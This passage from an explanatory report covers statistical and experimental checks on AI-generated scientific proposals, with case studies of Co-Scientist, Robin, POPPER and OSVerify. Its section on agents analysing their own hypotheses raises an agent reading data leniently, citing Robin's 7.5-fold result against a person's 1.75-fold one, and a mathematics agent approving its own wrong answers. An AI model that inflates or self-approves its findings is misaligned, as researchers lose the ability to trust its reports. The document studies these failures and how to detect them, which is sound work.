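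One study tested a method for calculating prediction intervals on a fluorescent protein. Other researchers had already measured the brightness of all 8,192 variants at 13 positions, so every prediction could be checked. The study trained models on 96 to 384 variants and varied how strongly the design program favoured high predictions. The 90% intervals contained the true brightness about 90% to 92% of the time. But with little data and a strong preference for high predictions, many intervals covered the entire range of brightness in the dataset, which made them useless to the designer.

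The interval widths can still help a designer decide how strongly to favor high scores. For red brightness, the predictions kept rising as the researchers increased this preference, but beyond a moderate setting the lower end of the interval became less likely to exceed the brightness of an existing protein. A designer who looked only at the predictions would have chosen too strong a setting. In a second test, on the protein shell of a virus that carries gene therapies, more than 17% of the designs at the strongest setting had infinite intervals, and Fannjiang and colleagues suggested a weaker setting as an acceptable compromise.

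The main practical difficulty is calculating the weights. Most design programs do not output the probability of producing a particular sequence, as *Is novelty predictable?* (2023) notes. A team can estimate it by running the program many times, which takes few resources because nobody has to make the designs. In a project with several rounds, each choice depends on all the earlier ones. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, prove that conformal prediction can in theory handle any such series of choices. They describe the general calculation as exceedingly impractical and derive workable versions for particular cases.

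### Estimating an average from many predictions

Researchers often want an average over a whole population, such as the mean solubility of a compound library, rather than the value of one candidate. Prediction-powered inference combines a large number of predictions with a small number of measurements for this purpose:

estimate = average prediction + average measured error

The error here is the measurement minus the prediction. Suppose a model predicts the solubility of 10,000 compounds, and the average prediction is 52. A laboratory then measures 100 other compounds chosen at random from the same library and finds an average error of −3. The estimated average solubility is 52 − 3, or 49. The model's bias cancels out because it shifts the average prediction and the average error by equal amounts in opposite directions.

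The gain in precision can be large. Suppose the true solubilities have a standard deviation of 10, the predictions 9 and the errors 4. The 100 measurements alone would give a standard error of 10/√100, or 1.0. The combined estimate has a standard error of

√(9²/10,000 + 4²/100) = √(0.0081 + 0.16) = 0.41

To reach the same precision by measurement alone, the laboratory would need about 595 compounds.

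Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 measured errors. Even with a million predictions, the standard error would still be 0.40, so the team can improve the estimate much further only by measuring more compounds or using a better model. A bad enough model makes the estimate worse than the plain average of the measurements. If the errors had a standard deviation of 12, for example, the standard error would be 1.2, and the team would do better to ignore the predictions.

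The method requires the measured compounds to be chosen at random. Laboratories usually measure the compounds that look most promising, and choosing them this way means the model will have overrated many of them. The average error in such a sample would be too negative for the library as a whole, and adding it to the average prediction would make the library look less soluble than it is. A team using this method should therefore set aside part of its laboratory budget to measure compounds picked at random.

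## Running the experiment that confirms or refutes

Outside mathematics, a hypothesis has to pass an experiment before anyone can call it true, and one positive experiment is rarely enough. A positive result should convince a team more if the experiment was good and the hypothesis was likely beforehand. When a system can produce a hundred hypotheses overnight, most of them are probably wrong, so testing them requires good experiments.

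### What one positive result is worth

Suppose a laboratory tests 5,000 hypotheses, of which 1 in 50 is true. The experiment detects 80% of real effects (its power) and has a false-positive rate of 5%. The laboratory then runs a second, independent experiment on every hypothesis that passed the first.

| | True hypotheses | False hypotheses | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 100 | 4,900 | 2% |
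| Positive once | 80 | 245 | 25% |
| Positive twice | 64 | about 12 | 84% |

About 25% of hypotheses that test positive once are true, compared with about 84% of those that test positive twice. The second round needs 325 more experiments, 6.5% as many as the first. Requiring two positive results misses 36 of the 100 true hypotheses.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. Each positive result multiplies the odds that the hypothesis is true by the power divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.80/0.05, or 16. The starting odds of 1 to 49 become 16 to 49 after one positive result and 256 to 49 after two. If the earlier reviews and computer filters raise the share of true hypotheses from 1 in 50 to 1 in 5, a single positive result is right 80% of the time.

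The 84% holds only if the two experiments' errors are independent. If half of the 245 false positives came from a flaw that both experiments share, such as a contaminated reagent, only 33% of the hypotheses that tested positive in both would be true.

The strength of the evidence from a negative result also depends on power. In the example, the laboratory rejects 4,675 hypotheses in the first round, of which only 20 (0.4%) are true, so a negative result comes close to refuting a hypothesis. With a power of 20%, 1.7% of the rejected hypotheses would be true, compared with 2% of all the hypotheses before the experiment, so the laboratory would learn almost nothing from a negative result.

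### Designing the test

The stroke hypothesis from the paper review predicts at least 20% more brain damage in mice given an antibiotic for two weeks before a stroke than in untreated mice. The full prediction already specifies the direction, size and timing of the effect. For a good design, the team should also write down how it will measure the damage, which animals it will exclude and how it will analyse the data before the first mouse gets the drug.

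The untreated mice are the negative control. They should receive the same liquid by the same route, without the antibiotic, because two weeks of daily handling could itself affect their recovery. The positive control is a group given something already known to enlarge strokes. If that group shows no extra damage, the experiment could not have detected an effect of the antibiotic either, so a negative result would be uninformative. A third control tests the proposed cause by giving the antibiotic to mice raised without gut bacteria. It should make no difference in these mice, and if it does, it must be acting in some other way.

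These controls show whether the hypothesis is right, but to learn whether the AI system helped find it, the team also needs to test candidates from other sources. It can include candidates chosen by experts to see whether the system does better than people, and randomly drawn ones to measure how often an arbitrary candidate tests positive. In a cell experiment, adding twenty random compounds to the same plates costs little.

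Blinding keeps people's expectations from biasing what they see. Somebody outside the experiment assigns mice to groups at random and labels the cages with codes, and the person who outlines the damaged area on each brain scan doesn't know which group each code represents. The same codes can hide whether a candidate came from the AI system, an expert or the random list.

An orthogonal assay measures the same property by a different physical principle. The team could measure the damage by magnetic resonance imaging in the living mouse and later by staining slices of its brain. An error in the scanner's settings would affect only the first measurement.

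Replication by another group can catch errors that a laboratory cannot see in its own work. It matters especially for this hypothesis because mice from different suppliers carry different gut bacteria. However, outside replication is the most expensive precaution, while coded labels cost almost nothing. A team can therefore blind every experiment and save outside replication for the few results it intends to act on.

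### Co-Scientist's leukaemia drugs

Among hypothesis generators, Google's Co-Scientist probably has the best-documented tests of its drug candidates. Gottweis and colleagues used it to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia (AML), an aggressive blood cancer. The table shows the candidates' progress through two runs.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| What the experts saw | 30 top-ranked proposals | A ranked list of drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against AML |
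| Drugs the experts chose | 5 | 3 |
| Drugs that inhibited cell viability | 3 (binimetinib, pacritinib, cerivastatin) | 1 (KIRA6) |

The first run's success rate of three in five reflects the work of both the system and the oncologists. Nobody tested the other 25 proposals, so the share of all 30 that would have worked could be anywhere from 10% to 93%. The study also didn't test randomly chosen drugs for comparison. The chance of at least three successes among five random drugs would be about 1% if 10% of such drugs inhibited these cells at the concentrations tested, but about a third if 40% did.

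The three successful drugs from the first run were not new ideas either, since each already had some evidence behind it. Binimetinib had shown limited benefit in an earlier trial on patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, but experiments on cells in a dish cannot test that proposal.

The second run is the harder test because it excluded drugs with earlier laboratory evidence and Co-Scientist worked without expert feedback. The researchers tested KIRA6 on four leukaemia cell lines, chosen to cover different subtypes, and on TK6, a line of non-cancerous blood cells, as a control. They measured the IC50, the drug concentration that produces half the maximum inhibition, so a lower IC50 means the cells are more sensitive to the drug.

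| Cell line | IC50 of KIRA6 (nanomolar) | Sensitivity compared with the control |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | 10 | 18 times higher |
| NOMO-1 | 144 | 1.25 times higher |
| TK6 (control) | 180 | |
| HL-60 | 870 | 4.8 times lower |
| MOLM-13 | 1,750 | 9.7 times lower |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasize the 18-fold gap in sensitivity to KIRA6 between KG-1a and the TK6 control cells, which they say may allow a dose that harms the cancer and spares healthy cells. But two of the four leukaemia lines are less sensitive than TK6, so a dose strong enough to stop those cancers would do more harm to the control cells. Without the TK6 comparison, KIRA6 would have appeared to work against all four lines. The researchers suggest that it may work best on primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells such as KG-1a. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results and based it mainly on one cell line, so it needs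 to be tested on other primitive lines.

The two failures in the second run are also less certain than they look. Gottweis and colleagues report that nanvuranlat and leflunomide had limited effect on MOLM-13, the cell line that responded least to KIRA6. They might have dropped KIRA6 as well if they had judged it on MOLM-13 alone.

They also tested seven drug combinations that Co-Scientist proposed. Most were synergistic in MOLM-13, meaning that the drugs did more together than expected, but KG-1a showed a mixture of synergy and antagonism. Researchers have to define the expected effect beforehand. Suppose one drug kills 30% of cells and another kills 40%. Under the simplest standard, the pair's expected effect is that of the better drug, 40%. A stricter standard assumes that the drugs act independently, so 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, of the cells survive and 58% die. A pair that kills 50% is synergistic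 by the first standard and antagonistic by the second. The researchers used both standards for the triple combinations.

Each result comes from three independent experiments in the same study, and the researchers did not calculate a sample size in advance. They also did not blind the cell tests, reasoning that an automated plate reader takes the measurements. That is a reasonable defence of the readings, but people still prepare the plates and decide whether to exclude a faulty well. Coded labels would have blinded those steps as well.

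Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge the limits of cell-line experiments, calling theirs a viability check and the validation preliminary. A drug that kills leukaemia cells in a dish may never reach the bone marrow at a useful concentration, may damage other organs, or may fail because the tissue around a tumour protects it.

### AI choices against human choices in liver fibrosis

The leukaemia study had no comparison arm, but a related study of liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in a damaged liver, had a small one. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, asked Co-Scientist which of the proteins that control how DNA is packaged and marked might be involved in fibrosis. They tested three of its targets against two that one of the authors had picked from the literature.

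| Target | Chosen by | Did blocking it reduce fibrosis? |
|---|---|---|
| HDAC | Co-Scientist | Yes |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | Yes, with each of three drugs |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | No, and the drug was toxic |
| EZH2 | Author | No |
| SMARCA2/4 | Author | No |

Chance alone could easily produce the AI system's lead of two out of three against none out of two. Suppose two of the five targets were always going to work, whoever picked them. Five targets form ten possible pairs, and three of those pairs are entirely on Co-Scientist's list, so the probability of this split by luck is 0.3. If we count drugs instead of targets, the result is four out of five against none out of two, which has a probability of 0.14, but three of the four successes block the same protein and are hardly independent.

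Even three successes in one arm and three failures in the other would occur by chance 1 time in 20. A study would need about 80 candidates in each arm to distinguish a hit rate of 40% from one of 20% with 80% power. The people who choose the candidates should also be independent of the study, but here the only one was a member of the research team. Gottweis and colleagues say that experts selected the AI arm's three hypotheses from the AI's top-ranked ones, so that arm did not test the AI's choices alone.

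The experiment was a much stronger test of the drugs themselves. Guan and colleagues grew miniature livers from human stem cells and gave them TGFβ, a signalling protein that triggers fibrosis. Some received no TGFβ and others received it without a drug, which showed the full range from healthy to scarred. Three drugs that had blocked fibrosis in the group's earlier work were the positive controls, and all three worked again. The failure of the author's two choices is therefore informative, at least for these miniature livers. EZH2 blockers had reduced fibrosis in two mouse models, so the results from either the mice or the miniature livers are misleading about that target.

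The researchers counted cells as well as measuring scarring, because a drug could reduce scarring by killing the cells that make collagen, the main protein in scar tissue. They used several methods, not all of them independent. The main measurement was the glow of a fluorescent protein linked to a collagen gene. Flow cytometry, which measures cells one at a time, gave the same result but relied on the same glow. A stain that colours the collagen itself also gave the same result without relying on the glow, so it is better evidence than the flow cytometry.

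The miniature livers contain no immune cells, which play a large part in many liver diseases. The researchers also added each drug at the same time as TGFβ, so they tested whether the drug prevents scarring, but most patients already have scars when they see a doctor.

### Who did the work in Robin and the yeast laboratory

Co-Scientist only made proposals and suggested experiments. Two other systems also help interpret the results, so it matters more who did what.

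Robin is a set of AI agents from the research organisation FutureHouse. It searches the literature, proposes an experiment and candidate drugs, then analyses the data and proposes more. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping a layer of cells behind the retina to engulf debris more effectively, and ranked 30 drugs that might do so. The researchers tested the top five on a human cell line. Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, increased the cells' uptake. Based on those results, Robin proposed a second set of drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma.

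*Nature* published a later version of the work in May 2026, in the same week as the Co-Scientist paper. In a company post updated that month, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) say the published version adds tests on cells taken directly from human tissue. It also covers a second drug, KL001, which would act through the cells' daily rhythm. The treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials, according to Nature Asia's *AI research assistants that may accelerate scientific discovery* (2026).

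The original post calls the intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven", with people carrying out only the physical experiments. The preprint describes a larger role for people. Robin proposed feeding eye debris to the cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because they were available. The researchers also took drug concentrations from the literature, choosing the highest where there were several, and experts wrote the instructions for the agent that analysed the data.

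Two of these decisions affect what the result means. The beads glow only in an acidic compartment inside the cell, so a drug that made the compartment more acidic could increase the glow without increasing uptake. Repeating the test with real eye debris would be a useful orthogonal assay. The researchers also tested ripasudil at 100 micromolar but Y-27632 at only 20. Ripasudil may have outperformed Y-27632 because its dose was five times higher, and Ghareeb and colleagues agree that a definitive comparison needs more doses.

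The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The system combined about 60,000 recorded facts about brewer's yeast with chemical measurements and produced 1,933 candidate hypotheses involving 16 amino acids. A language model then designed the experiments and translated them into instructions for robots, which did much of the physical work. The researchers tested only a small selection of the hypotheses, on five amino acids, so the results are only weak evidence about the quality of the others.

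Several of the system's tested predictions failed. Arginine did not protect yeast from lithium, and glutamate did not protect it from formic acid. The researchers fed the glutamate data into a statistical model, which pointed to a different compound, aminoadipate. The system turned this into a new hypothesis and tested it in a new experiment, where growth in formic acid improved by about 7% for each millimolar of aminoadipate. The new experiment was essential because a search through many compounds in one dataset will nearly always find some that seem to explain the result, and the same data can't then confirm the explanation.

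The system also kept a record of its failures. When it later proposed that proline would help yeast resist formic acid, its database already held measurements that contradicted the idea, because the researchers had used proline as a control. The system gave the experiment a lower priority, which saved a laboratory run.

The table compares all four projects.

| | Who chose what to test | Who ran the experiments | Who analysed the data |
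|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia | Experts, from the system's proposals | Researchers | Researchers |
| Co-Scientist, fibrosis | Experts, from the system's proposals; one author for the comparison | Researchers | Researchers, most of them from Google's parent company |
| Robin | Researchers, from the system's ranking | Researchers | An AI agent, with a separate analysis by a person |
| Chalmers | Researchers, from the system's hypotheses | Robots, with people moving plates and refilling supplies | The system's software, with researchers feeding data back |

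People made the final choice of what to test in every project, so none of the projects shows how well an AI system would choose alone. For the fibrosis entry in the last column, the laboratory data came from authors with no stake in Alphabet, which owns the system under test, but 12 of the 16 people credited with analysing the data worked for the company.

### POPPER's sequential tests

A system that designs one experiment after another can accept a false hypothesis by stopping at the first success. For example, an agent that tests up to five unrelated consequences of a false hypothesis at the 5% level has about a 23% chance of a false positive. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system that limits this chance to 5% however many tests the agent runs.

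POPPER starts from the null hypothesis, the claim that there is no effect, for instance that a gene called GRAP2 does not regulate the immune signal IL-2. One agent proposes something measurable that ought to be true if the null hypothesis is. A second agent tests it and reports a p-value, the probability of data at least this extreme if there is no effect. The system converts each p-value into an e-value with the formula

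e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that the team fixes beforehand. With κ = 0.5, this is 0.5/√p. The system multiplies the e-values together and rejects the null hypothesis when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable false-positive rate. For a rate of 5%, the product has to reach 20.

| Test | p-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
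| 2 | 0.36 | 0.83 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 5.0 | 20.8 |

The first test would have been enough under the usual rule, but here the agent must continue. The second test provides weak evidence and lowers the total. The third raises the total above 20, so the agent can stop.

An e-value is like the payout on a £1 stake in a game that is fair if the null hypothesis is true. A gambler who starts with £1 and keeps staking everything has, on average, no more than £1 after any number of rounds. The chance of ever reaching £20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, even if the gambler checks the balance after each round and decides when to stop. This protection makes each test less decisive, because with κ = 0.5 a single test can reach 20 only if its p-value is 0.000625 or less.

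Despite its name, POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis rather than the scientist's idea. If the product never reaches 20, the idea remains unconfirmed, but the system has not shown it to be false.

The guarantee depends on assumptions that Huang and colleagues say a language model does not automatically satisfy. The most demanding is that each tested claim follows from the null hypothesis. In the paper's example, the agent compares GRAP2's activity in immune tissue with its activity elsewhere. But a gene can be more active in immune tissue without regulating IL-2. If that were true of GRAP2, the system would wrongly conclude that it regulates IL-2, even though the statistics correctly showed that it is an immune gene. The main safeguard is another language model that scores each test's relevance, and it gave this test 0.8.

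The agents must also choose each test without any information about its result. This is easy to ensure with a new experiment, but not with a public dataset that the language model may have seen in training. Huang and colleagues warn that the model could pick tests that its training data already showed would succeed, and they recommend using data unlikely to have been in its training set. The agents must base the decision to stop only on the results so far.

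Huang and colleagues tested POPPER in six fields, including biology and economics, and report that it controlled false positives. It performed about as well as nine biostatisticians and computational biologists, in a tenth of the time. These trials used existing datasets. The method would also accept p-values from laboratory experiments, but it cannot check whether those experiments were sound or contaminated.

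### When the proposer reads the result

Many research agents now handle the whole process from idea to conclusion. *The more you automate, the less you see* lists seven such systems and reports that three, all in computer science, generate the hypothesis, run the experiment and write the paper. One of the three also reviews the paper. *Closing the Empirical Loop* describes a system for studies with human participants in which one master agent coordinates everything, including the methods and the data analysis.

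A scientist testing a favourite idea faces the same temptation, but usually has colleagues who would like to prove it wrong. An agent that has just argued for a hypothesis will be influenced by that argument when it interprets the data, unless somebody removes the argument from its context. Data analysis also involves many choices. In flow cytometry, for example, the analyst decides which signals come from single living cells and discards the rest, and two competent analysts will draw the boundaries differently.

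Robin's analysis agent found that ripasudil increased uptake 7.5-fold, while a person who analysed the same experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. If the acceptance criterion had been a doubling, the drug would have passed by the agent's analysis and failed by the person's. Ghareeb and colleagues describe the two methods as similar apart from a correction for background signal, which turned out to be minimal and so does not explain the fourfold gap.

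This is a single case, and it doesn't show that the agent favoured its own candidate. The person's analysis confirmed the agent's in the first round of drugs, and the two gave similar results for gene activity. The person could also be wrong, and repeating the experiment with a different assay would be the best way to find out. But FutureHouse discovered the discrepancy only because somebody redid the analysis, and a fully automated system would have reported 7.5.

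Running the agent several times helps only partly. Robin can run ten separate analyses of the same data and look for a consensus, which evens out random differences between runs but doesn't remove mistakes that all ten share. Aletheia, the mathematics agent, likewise approved many of its own wrong answers.

Even slightly lenient interpretation of data makes positive results much less reliable. Suppose an agent interprets ambiguous data generously, so that its false-positive rate is 20% instead of 5%. If 1 in 50 hypotheses is true and the power is 80%, a positive result is right about 8% of the time, compared with 25% at the lower false-positive rate. Two positive results in a row are right about 25% of the time, so the laboratory needs two experiments to get the evidence that one would provide under the stricter interpretation.

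The simplest protection is to write the analysis code before the data exist and run it unchanged. If the analysis needs judgement, the team can replace the drug names with codes and give the data to a person or a separate agent that has not seen the hypothesis. If the team uses an agent, a different language model is preferable because two copies of the same one are likely to make the same mistakes.

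A team can also directly measure how often an agent finds effects that don't exist. It takes data from a finished experiment, randomly shuffles the "drug" and "control" labels to make 100 datasets, and asks the agent whether the drug worked in each one. A valid analysis at the 5% level should find an effect in about five of them. If the agent finds an effect in 20, its false-positive rate is about 20%, whatever p-values it reports.

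## Handing the result to the person who decides

After a candidate or hypothesis passes its checks, someone has to decide whether to pay for the next check. That person rarely has time to review all the work, so the decision depends on what the team shows them.

### The evidence record

An evidence record is a short document that gives the decision-maker the claim, the case for and against it, and a way to trace the claim to the data. The table shows an example for a hypothetical compound.

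| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question given to the system | Find a compound that blocks enzyme E in human cells, at no more than £5,000 a test |
| Claim | Compound 17 halves the enzyme's activity at 100 nanomolar or less |
| Evidence for | Two similar compounds block the enzyme; 23 of 25 predicted poses agree |
| Evidence against | A third similar compound has no effect |
| Probability of success | 12% according to the model; 6% after correction against 200 earlier tests |
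| Tests | Passed the physical checks and the toxicity screen; failed one of two solubility predictions |
| Alternatives discarded | 9,950 of 10,000 by computer, 49 by a chemist |
| Sources | Model version, prompt, data, code and logs behind each entry |

The record starts with the question because a system can give a good answer to the wrong question. In the Whitehead Institute case, which Elie Dolgin reported in *Nature* in September 2026, Anna Pertl and Kalon Overholt spent about an hour correcting Co-Scientist's question, which also removed a second error. According to Infobae, the system had treated the protein clusters as always switching genes on, when some switch them off. Someone who saw only the winning strategy could not have told which version of the question it answered.

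The number of discarded alternatives affects how impressive a good score is, because the best of 100 useless compounds may score well by chance.

Such choices are often hard to see in a finished paper. *The more you automate, the less you see* describes a language model used to detect three faults in the work of AI scientist systems: data leakage, metrics chosen to flatter the results, and reporting only the best of several results. With the paper alone, the model was right 46% to 54% of the time, which is about chance. With the code and logs added, it was right 70% to 80% of the time. It caught 32% of the cases of selective reporting from the paper alone and 67% with the code and logs.

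If each claim is linked to its source, an expert can check the claims that matter most. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead the Co-Scientist project, told Google DeepMind that one invented claim on page 10 can invalidate an entire output. If a report contains 50 independent claims and each has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 50 are right is about 60%.

The probability in the record should come from comparison with measurements. Google DeepMind calls this kind of calibration an unsolved problem for open-ended scientific reasoning, so a language model's "12%" may mean very little. The team can use the system's track record instead. If three of its last 40 proposals succeeded in experiments, the success rate is 7.5%, with a wide 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 20%.

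Zitnik suggests that AI should maintain the record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it, while scientists choose the experiments. Bisht and colleagues would go further and register every AI-generated hypothesis in a central repository before anyone tests it, which would make the failures visible too. Failures are useful data, and Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a model trained on unpublished failed syntheses was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds.

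### When a test is worth its cost

A simple rule is to test a candidate when

probability of success × value of success > cost of the test

If a test costs £5,000 and a success is worth £100,000, the threshold for testing is a 5% chance of success (5,000/100,000). Compound 17, with a 6% chance, is just worth testing, because the average gain is £6,000 − £5,000, or £1,000. Most tests at this threshold will fail, so a team that expects one success in 20 should not treat ten failures in a row as proof that its method is broken.

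An overconfident model leads the team to run too many tests. In an invented example, a model proposes 100 candidates and assigns each one at least twice its true probability.

| Group | Candidates | Stated probability | True probability | True average gain per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30% | 15% | £10,000 |
| B | 30 | 12% | 6% | £1,000 |
| C | 50 | 8% | 2% | −£3,000 |

Every stated probability exceeds 5%, so the team tests all 100 candidates. It expects to gain £860,000 but gains only £80,000 on average. If it had known the true probabilities, it would have tested only groups A and B and gained £230,000 with half the tests.

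The whole loss comes from group C, because only its candidates cross the threshold when the probabilities are corrected. Halving the probabilities in group A changes the budget forecast but not the decision. Calibration therefore matters most near the threshold, which is also where it takes the most data. To show with 95% confidence that group C's success rate is below 5%, the team would need 59 failures in a row, which would cost £295,000 at £5,000 each. Using results from earlier projects would be much cheaper, if the candidates were similar.

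If the laboratory can run only 20 tests, the overconfidence in this example does no harm, because group A still ranks first. But if the team compared candidates from two models, a candidate with a stated probability of 20% and a true probability of 4% would wrongly rank above one whose stated and true probabilities are both 10%.

The rule also assumes that the test is perfect. Suppose it detects only 80% of working candidates and passes 5% of duds, each of which costs another £20,000 in follow-up work. The threshold then rises from 5% to about 7.4%, and Compound 17 is no longer worth testing.

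A cheap pilot can make a candidate below the threshold worth testing. At a 4% probability of success, going straight to the full test loses £1,000 on average. Suppose a £500 pilot passes 90% of candidates that work and 20% of those that don't, and the team runs the full test only after a pass. If the full test is again perfect, the team spends an average of £500 on the pilot and £1,140 on full tests, and gains £3,600 from successes. With the pilot, the candidate is worth £1,960 on average.

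The value of success is harder to estimate for a basic discovery than for a product, and it can change during a project. If a company needs only one drug, a second success may be worth £30,000 instead of £100,000, which raises the threshold to about 17%. A worthwhile test can also require more time or money than is available. Co-Scientist's strategy for MYC looked promising until Pertl specified the time and budget of a doctorate.

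### Saving expert time by proposing errors

Time limits expert review, as does money. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) study how to reduce the number of worthless AI solutions people must read without losing the rare good ones. Their method, OSVerify, is based on the idea that confirming a proposed error is easier than finding one.

It works on written mathematical solutions, in four steps.

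1. A language model divides the solution into two parts, then divides each part again if it can.
2. An "error proposer" examines the whole solution and each part, and lists anything that might be wrong. It sees the full solution each time, so that it does not mistake missing context for a gap in the argument.
3. An "error validator" judges each proposed error 16 times as substantial, minor or not real.
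4. The solution's score is the highest share of "substantial" verdicts that any one error receives. If the score reaches a fixed threshold, the system rejects the solution. Otherwise an expert reads it.

Nie and colleagues tested the underlying idea with one model on research-level problems. They measured how well it could tell bad work from good, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging specific proposed errors.

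The proposer can be wrong often as long as the validator rarely is. If a correct solution attracts 20 false objections and the validator independently confirms each with a probability of 1%, the system will reject that solution about 18% of the time. So the researchers also trained a version of the validator to distinguish substantial errors from minor or imaginary ones.

The table compares OSVerify with a single verdict from a language model and with voting, in which the model judges the whole solution 16 times. It shows the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of the valid ones. All figures are for the model gpt-oss-120b.

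| Test set | Single verdict | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (student competition) | 0% | 38% | 70% | 90% |
| Hard2Verify (competition) | 54% | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research) | 0% | 36% | 58% | 62% |

A zero means that the method could not meet the 5% limit and had to pass every solution. Compared with voting, OSVerify left experts 46% fewer invalid solutions to read on average, or 57% fewer with the trained validator. Under a stricter limit that allowed no valid solution to be lost, the untrained version rejected nothing on Putnam100.

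The saving in expert time also depends on how rare valid solutions are. Nie and colleagues give the average number of reviews for each valid solution found as

1 + (1 − p)(1 − T) / (p(1 − F))

where p is the share of solutions that are valid, T is the share of invalid ones that the system rejects, and F is the share of valid ones that it rejects by mistake. Take p as 5%, close to the 13 in 200 of Aletheia's graded Erdős answers that were correct and answered the intended question. With no filter, an expert reads 20 solutions to find a valid one. At the rates for research problems in the table, voting reduces that to 13.8, OSVerify to 9.4 and the trained version to 8.5. If only 1% of solutions are valid, an expert using OSVerify still has to read about 45.

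These savings are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same solutions they used to measure performance. A laboratory would have to set its threshold on older solutions whose validity it already knew. The researchers also used fairly weak models, to imitate problems too hard for a model to solve, so the results are weak evidence of how a frontier model would do.

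The team ran OSVerify with stronger models on 11 OpenAI preprints, each with a claimed solution to a central problem in some area of mathematics. It found mistakes in all 11, which human experts confirmed. The main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected. Such checks are useful to an author revising a paper, but finding mistakes in every paper doesn't help a busy expert decide which to read first. For that, the tool has to distinguish reliably between substantial and minor errors.

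All of this evidence comes from mathematics, where a careful reader can confirm an error from the text alone. In biology, a validator could confirm that a hypothesis contradicts a published measurement, but not that a proposed mechanism is wrong when nobody has done the experiment.

### Reviewing at random or by stakes

In OSVerify, the expert reads the items that pass the filter, which suits a set where most items are wrong. When most items are right, as with a good surrogate's predictions, the expert should instead read the items that the filter flags as suspect.

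Suppose a system produces 200 predictions a week, 20 of them seriously wrong, and an expert has time to check 40. An error costs £100,000 in a high-stakes group of 20 predictions and £1,000 in the other 180. Errors are equally common in both groups, so they would cost £218,000 a week if nobody checked anything. Suppose also that the 40 predictions with the highest error scores include 70% of the errors in each group.

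| How the expert chooses 40 | Errors found, on average | Loss prevented, on average |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4 | £43,600 |
| Highest error scores | 14 | £152,600 |
| All 20 costly cases, then 20 others at random | 4 | £202,000 |

Reviewing by stakes finds no more errors than a random sample, but it prevents over four times as much loss. Reviewing by error score finds the most errors, though most of them would have caused little loss. The ranking could change with other numbers. If every error caused the same loss, reviewing by error score would prevent the most loss by a wide margin.

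The random sample does worst in the table, but only it shows how often the system is wrong overall. It can also reveal kinds of error that the scoring model never flags, or cases whose stakes the team has underestimated. The team could reasonably check all 20 high-stakes cases, the ten others with the highest error scores, and ten at random. Over a year the random checks would total about 500, enough to estimate the error rate to within two or three percentage points.

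### Following a model too often or too little

An expert can misuse even good evidence. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means distinguishing correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly.

To measure this, researchers ask people for an answer before and after they see the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that only cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's are informative. In the invented example below, an expert judges 100 candidates.

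| Before the advice | Cases | Expert switches to the model's answer | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 40 | | 40 |
| Expert right, model wrong | 20 | 4 (over-reliance) | 16 |
| Expert wrong, model right | 30 | 18 | 18 (the other 12 are under-reliance) |
| Both wrong | 10 | | 0 |

The expert alone would be right 60% of the time and the model alone 70%. Together they reach 74%, compared with 90% if the expert always knew when to trust the model. Here, under-reliance loses three times as many right answers as over-reliance. The ten cases where both are wrong are the most dangerous, because when the expert and the model agree, nobody has a reason to look again.

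There is little evidence about working scientists. Bao and colleagues' survey showed that scientists prefer AI ideas resembling their own, but it measured their opinions of ideas, not whether advice improved or worsened their decisions. The measurements below come from groups other than working scientists.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering quiz questions with AI help. The teams missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from correct advice, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had been right. Both rates were low overall but rose sharply when answers coincided. When the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, the rate at which teams were misled exceeded 10%. When one AI backed a team's own wrong answer, the team passed up correct advice 64.5% of the time. A laboratory that shows an expert three models that agree should therefore say whether they were trained on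 the same data. The study also found that teams good at answering questions were not necessarily good at using AI.

Explanations seem to help less than one might hope. In a preregistered experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) varied how much detail accompanied advice that was right 75% of the time. People used the advice appropriately in 61.8% of cases when they saw only an overall recommendation, and in 66.9% when they also saw an explanation and separate advice for each type of data. But the added detail made people follow the advice more often without making them better at spotting bad advice. When most advice is right, following more of it raises the score by itself. If people follow 10 percentage points more of all advice, they gain 7.5 points from the correct three-quarters and lose 2.5 from the rest. Someone who followed every recommendation would have scored 75%, higher than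 any of the groups.

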